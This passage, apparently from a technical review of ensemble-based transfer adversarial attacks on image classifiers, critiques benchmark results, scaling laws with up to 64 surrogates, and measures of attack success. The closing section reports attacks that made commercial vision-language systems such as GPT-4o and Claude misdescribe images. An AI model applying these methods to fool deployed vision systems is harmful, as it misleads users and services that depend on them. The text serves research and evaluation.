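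## Benchmarks, larger ensembles and tests on commercial systems

Nearly every result so far comes from the people who designed the attack and also chose the surrogates, the target models and the rival methods. A benchmark fixes those choices for all the attacks it compares. Wang and colleagues ran eight ensemble methods on the same 1,000 photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. For all eight, they list the same four CNNs as surrogates, namely ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and Inception-v3.

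### An average that includes the surrogates

The benchmark reports each method's average success over 13 models, four of which are the surrogates themselves. Plain averaging scores 66.8%, and SVRE, which corrects for the variance between the surrogates' gradients, scores 66.2%. Both attacks fool the surrogates almost every time, which raises these scores without measuring transfer. On the four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), plain averaging scores 54.4% and SVRE scores 54.2%. The table splits all eight results by group of models. The last column covers five defended models, some of which clean the image before classifying it.

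| Attack | All 13 models | The four CNNs | Transformers | Defended models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA | 74.1% | 98.9% | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| AdaEA | 67.1% | 99.6% | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| Plain averaging | 66.8% | 99.7% | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| SVRE | 66.2% | 99.6% | 54.2% | 49.2% |
| SMER | 65.3% | 96.0% | 55.3% | 48.7% |
| Common weakness | 59.7% | 96.8% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| LGV | 58.8% | 91.3% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
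| Ghost Networks | 43.9% | 74.7% | 24.7% | 34.5% |

On the transformers alone, SMER rises from fifth place to second and AdaEA drops from second to fifth. These two, plain averaging and SVRE are all within 1.3 points of one another, so with 1,000 images their order means little. The larger gaps are more informative, with MBA 16 points ahead of the next method and the common weakness attack 15 points behind plain averaging.

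Wang and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that adjusting the surrogates' weights or regularising their gradients beats plain averaging. They cite four such methods: SVRE, AdaEA, SMER and the common weakness attack. Over all 13 models, AdaEA beats plain averaging by 0.3 points and the other three do worse than plain averaging. On the transformers, only SMER beats it, by 0.9 points.

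The common weakness attack's result fits Chen and colleagues' results with four ordinary ResNets, where the search for closeness also reduced success on transformers. As in that test, none of the benchmark's surrogates is related to a transformer. The attack almost always fooled three of its four surrogates, but it fooled the fourth, ResNet-50, only 87.1% of the time.

### Many versions of one network

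MBA fine-tunes a network and then samples its weights from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over weights that fit the training data. MBA, LGV and Ghost Networks all appear to have used only ResNet-50 as a surrogate, rather than all four listed surrogates. Ghost Networks fooled ResNet-50 99.3% of the time but Inception-v3 only 51.6%, whereas attacks that clearly used Inception-v3's gradients fooled it at least 96% of the time. In the benchmark's targeted test, MBA made ResNet-50 output the target label 97.1% of the time but succeeded on Inception-v3 only 39.4% of the time, compared with 98.9% for plain averaging on Inception-v3.

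If so, versions of a single CNN did 17 points better on transformers than four different CNNs did. This is some evidence against the view that an ensemble mainly needs a variety of architectures. It doesn't show that variety among the versions helped, because the fine-tuning may have made ResNet-50 a better surrogate, as some kinds of training did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

Ghost Networks creates its versions without any training, by dropping units at random and disturbing the network's skip connections. Its mean of 24.7% on the transformers is barely above the 23% that a momentum attack reached with ResNet-50 alone. Its 9.9% on Swin pulls the mean down, but that figure is out of line with its other results and may be an error. Having many versions of a network is evidently not enough if the versions are no better as surrogates.

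Including the surrogates in the mean has the greatest effect in the targeted test. Plain averaging ranks third of six methods with an overall mean of 26.2%, but over 99% of that comes from its own surrogates. It made the transformers output the target label only 0.6% of the time, compared with 41% for MBA and 38% for SASD-WS, which uses distillation and sharpness-aware minimisation to improve the surrogate before the attack. SVRE made even its own surrogates output the target label only 9% to 50% of the time, so its search seems to have failed before transfer became a factor.

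The benchmark also tests attacks that use ResNet-50 as their only surrogate. Here are the mean success rates of five of them on the same four transformers, in untargeted attacks:

| Attack on ResNet-50 alone | Success on transformers |
|---|---|
| Momentum | 23% |
| RAP | 43% |
| PGN | 67% |
| MEF | 82% |
| OPS | 95% |

The table includes the flatness attacks RAP, PGN and MEF, as well as OPS, which averages gradients over many random transformations and perturbations. MEF with one surrogate scored 27 points higher than plain averaging with four. RAP also did well in this table, although with Chen and colleagues' four ResNets it scored slightly below the momentum attack.

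Wang and colleagues advise against comparing different categories of attack, because an attacker can combine them. They also warn that many recent attacks succeed because of extra gradient computations, which the benchmark does not equalise. The single-surrogate results still show that high transfer to transformers does not require four CNNs. They don't show how much a second, third or fourth surrogate would add to a search as strong as MEF, because the benchmark ran its ensembles with a momentum attack by default.

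### Rankings change with the models

The benchmark ranks the attacks differently from the papers that introduced them. In the AdaEA paper, AdaEA led SVRE by more than 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the two are level on the benchmark's transformers. Tang and colleagues found SMER 9 points ahead of AdaEA with four CNNs as surrogates and transformers as targets, but the gap on the benchmark is 1 point. The common weakness attack did much better than the momentum attack when its ensemble included two adversarially trained models, but on the benchmark it did much worse than plain averaging.

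Some of this may come from details that the papers treat as minor. Wang and colleagues point out that the newer published weights for the ResNet family were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust, so two papers that name ResNet-50 may have used quite different models. Some studies test images whose colour values are not whole numbers, and an attacker would have to round those values to save an ordinary image file.

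*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) deliberately varies the surrogates and target models. The benchmark has 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and focuses on attacks that also query the target model. These attacks build an example against the surrogates, test it on the target, and use the response to adjust each surrogate's weight. In principle, this addresses a problem from the theory of averaged gradients, that the best weights depend on a target model the attacker cannot inspect. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reported that 20 surrogates and an average of three queries were enough for successful targeted attacks on various models. The other methods in the comparison use between three and ten surrogates.

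Brau and colleagues found that current methods did worse than simple baselines in every scenario they tested. Changing the ensemble weights after a query never improved on plain averaging. Using queries only to check whether an example had succeeded worked better. The published success of the earlier methods may therefore come more from having several attempts than from finding better weights.

They also report that success depended mostly on the pool of surrogates. Homogeneous pools transferred well, while "cross-family ensembles sharply reduce ASR" (attack success rate). They attribute most of the gains to similarity between the surrogates and the target model. They group "diverse or mismatched surrogates" together, although a pool can be diverse and still include a relative of the target. If only one member is a relative, averaging dilutes its gradient with less useful ones, and a pool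 of relatives should do better. The finding therefore supports coverage as an explanation. Although it seems to contradict the case for mixing architecture families, it does not establish that diversity is harmful when coverage is equal.

Rankings are also unreliable when the target models are more robust. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue in *RobustBlack* that researchers have mostly tested transfer attacks on weak defences, and that the conclusions of earlier benchmarks do not hold against more robust models. Brau and colleagues call attacks on robust models an open problem.

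### Different measures of success

Wang and colleagues' benchmark and *BlackboxBench* (2023) would not be comparable even if they used the same models, because they count successes differently. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer, while *BlackboxBench* counts an example as transferred if the target model's answer changes. Suppose the target model already calls a photograph of a dog a cat. If it still answers "cat" after the attack, only Wang and colleagues count the example as a success, and if the answer changes to "dog", only *BlackboxBench* does.

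Success rate at a fixed budget also doesn't show how large a change an attack needs. An attack that needs a change of 4/255 and one that needs 16/255 both count as successful at 16/255. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) argue in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* that success rate alone is therefore not a sound measure, and they evaluate attacks by distortion, the size of the change to the image. In Chen and colleagues' six-surrogate tests, the budget also affected the gain from closeness, which nearly disappeared at 4/255 on ordinary attention models.

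### Up to 64 surrogates

*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes computing cost as what limits ensemble attacks in practice. Chuan Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, accepted the cost and tested ensembles of up to 64 classifiers. (They are not the group that introduced ensembles in 2016. The Chen here is the first author of the common weakness paper.)

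They ran targeted attacks on 100 photographs with five target labels: cat, car, ship, deer and bird. The budget was 8/255, and the method combined the common weakness attack with the frequency-altering attack SSA. They doubled the ensemble from one surrogate to 64, drawing the members at random from a fixed pool each time. The seven target models came from the Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt designs, none of which was in the pool. With N as the number of surrogates, the results roughly followed

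success rate = α · log N + C

C is the fitted success rate with one surrogate, and α is the slope, which for a given target label depended on the target model's architecture. Under this formula, every doubling of the number of surrogates adds the same number of points, so each extra model helps less. The paper reports an improvement of over 30% on ordinary classifiers. If that means 30 points between one surrogate and 64, each doubling added about 5 points, and the last 32 surrogates together added no more than the second one did. An attacker would therefore need exponentially more surrogates for success to rise steadily, which is less encouraging than "exponential convergence", the term Chuan Liu and colleagues use.

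The line must eventually level off, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Untargeted attacks reached that ceiling so easily that the researchers had to cut the perturbation budget to 2/255 to see a trend. For targeted attacks, they report no levelling off up to 64 surrogates. But the mean squared error of the fit was between 0.0023 and 0.0040, depending on the target label, or a typical error of 5 or 6 percentage points, so a gentle bend in the curve could go undetected. With few surrogates, the results also varied a great deal depending on which models were drawn.

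### A faster rate in theory

The paper's theory does not predict this formula. It assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from the population of target models, and that the search finds an isolated minimum inside the budget. The distance between the adversarial example and the best possible one then shrinks as 1/√N, and the shortfall in loss as 1/N. The 1/N rate is faster than the 1/√N rate in Yao and colleagues' bound because it describes only large ensembles close to a well-behaved minimum. If the shortfall halved with each doubling of N, each gain would be smaller than the last, whereas the fitted line gives the same gain each time.

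For cross-entropy loss, the paper derives an expected shortfall of D/(2N), where D is the number of colour values in the image and N is the number of surrogates. With 64 surrogates and images of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about 1,176, compared with a loss of 6.9 for an even guess among 1,000 labels. The derivation also equates the variance of the surrogates' gradients at the best example with the curvature of the loss there. Copies of a single model are a counterexample, because their gradients do not vary but the loss can still curve. Chuan Liu and colleagues treat the theorems as a sign of convergence and do not connect them with the measured curve, since their models do not meet the assumption of independent sampling.

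### More models, or more kinds of model?

The researchers deliberately varied the 64 surrogates, which range from AlexNet and VGG to plain vision transformers and include models trained on extra data. They drew each ensemble at random from this pool, so larger ensembles usually also had more architecture families.

By my count of the listed models, 53 are CNNs and 11 are transformers or hybrids with attention.

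The chance that a random ensemble contains at least one of those 11 is 17% with one surrogate, 54% with four and 97% with 16. Part of the early rise in success on Swin could therefore come from larger ensembles being more likely to include a transformer. Little of any gain beyond 16 surrogates can come from adding a first transformer, although it could come from adding a closer relative of the target model. To separate the effect of ensemble size from that of variety, an experiment would have to enlarge one ensemble within a single family and another across families, and compare them at each size.

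The way an attack combines gradients seems to matter more as the ensemble grows. When Chuan Liu and colleagues used the ordinary momentum attack with up to 30 surrogates, the average gradient shrank steadily as the members' gradients increasingly cancelled. Success still rose with the number of surrogates, but by less than with SVRE or the common weakness attack, and it did not follow the logarithmic line. The researchers say the short gradient halts the search, but the momentum attack rescales the average gradient and steps along its sign, so the gradient's length does not affect how far the image moves. The weaker results must come from the direction of the steps, or from the extra gradients that the other attacks compute within each step.

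Larger ensembles also helped against defences, even though they contained no adversarially trained surrogates. Success rose by more than 20% on two adversarially trained models, by more than 30% on DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image, and by more than 70% on a denoising defence. The paper concludes that adding surrogates can break state-of-the-art defences. *RobustBlack*'s warning about weak defences applies here, because the two adversarially trained models date from 2016 and 2017.

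### Tests on commercial systems

Commercial vision-language models describe images in words, so an attack on one succeeds if the description is wrong in the intended way. In an early test in 2023, Chen and colleagues attacked Google's chatbot Bard with 100 images. At the larger of their two budgets, Bard misdescribed 20% of the images without the common weakness method and 28% with it. They call their advantage over the baseline a large margin, but with two separate samples of 100, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 6 points. Using the same images for both attacks makes the comparison more precise, but we can't tell how much more from the two percentages alone.

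Chuan Liu and colleagues used an ensemble of 12 CLIP-type image encoders, which learn to match pictures with captions, to test six commercial systems from 2024. Another language model judged whether each system's description mentioned the target label. The averages below are over the five target labels.

| System | Average at 8/255 | Average at 16/255 | "Car" at 16/255 | "Cat" at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
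| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | 52% | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% | 42% | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% | 50% | 92% |
| Hunyuan-Vision | 47% | 84% | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% | 54% | 98% |

The abstract's claim of over 90% success on GPT-4o holds for three of the five target labels at the larger budget. For "car", the rate is close to 50% on every system, so success depends more on the label than on the system. With 100 images per label, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 points.

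The results at 16/255 need particular care. According to the paper, the original image has less influence as the budget grows from 8/255 to 16/255 and beyond, and the attack becomes a form of image generation. The perturbations also look more like the target object as the ensemble grows. A system that mentions a cat may then be describing something a person could also see. The measure counts a description as a success even if it also names the original object or mentions the noise. A stricter measure, which rejected descriptions that mentioned noise or poor quality, gave success rates of over 30% for most target labels at 8/255.

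Success on the commercial systems rose with the number of encoders, but this does not show that architectural variety helps. Eleven of the 12 encoders are vision transformers and the other is ConvNeXt, a CNN, and seven of them were trained on the same collection of captioned images. An ensemble almost entirely from one family therefore achieved high success on systems of unknown design. If one of those systems contains a similar encoder, which is possible, the result would be another example of coverage. The study did not compare this ensemble with a mixed one of the same size and quality.

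Outsiders cannot check this, because the companies do not publish the details of their image encoders or image preprocessing. They can also change either without notice, so it may be impossible to repeat a test a few months later. A difference between two ensembles on such a system could come from architecture, training data, gradient similarity or flatness, and neither the Bard test nor the later one varied these separately.

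Zhang and colleagues came closer with Baidu's image service by keeping the surrogate's architecture fixed and changing only its adversarial training. A similar test would compare ensembles of equal size that differed only in their mix of architectures or in the similarity of their gradients, using the same images on the same service within a short period.
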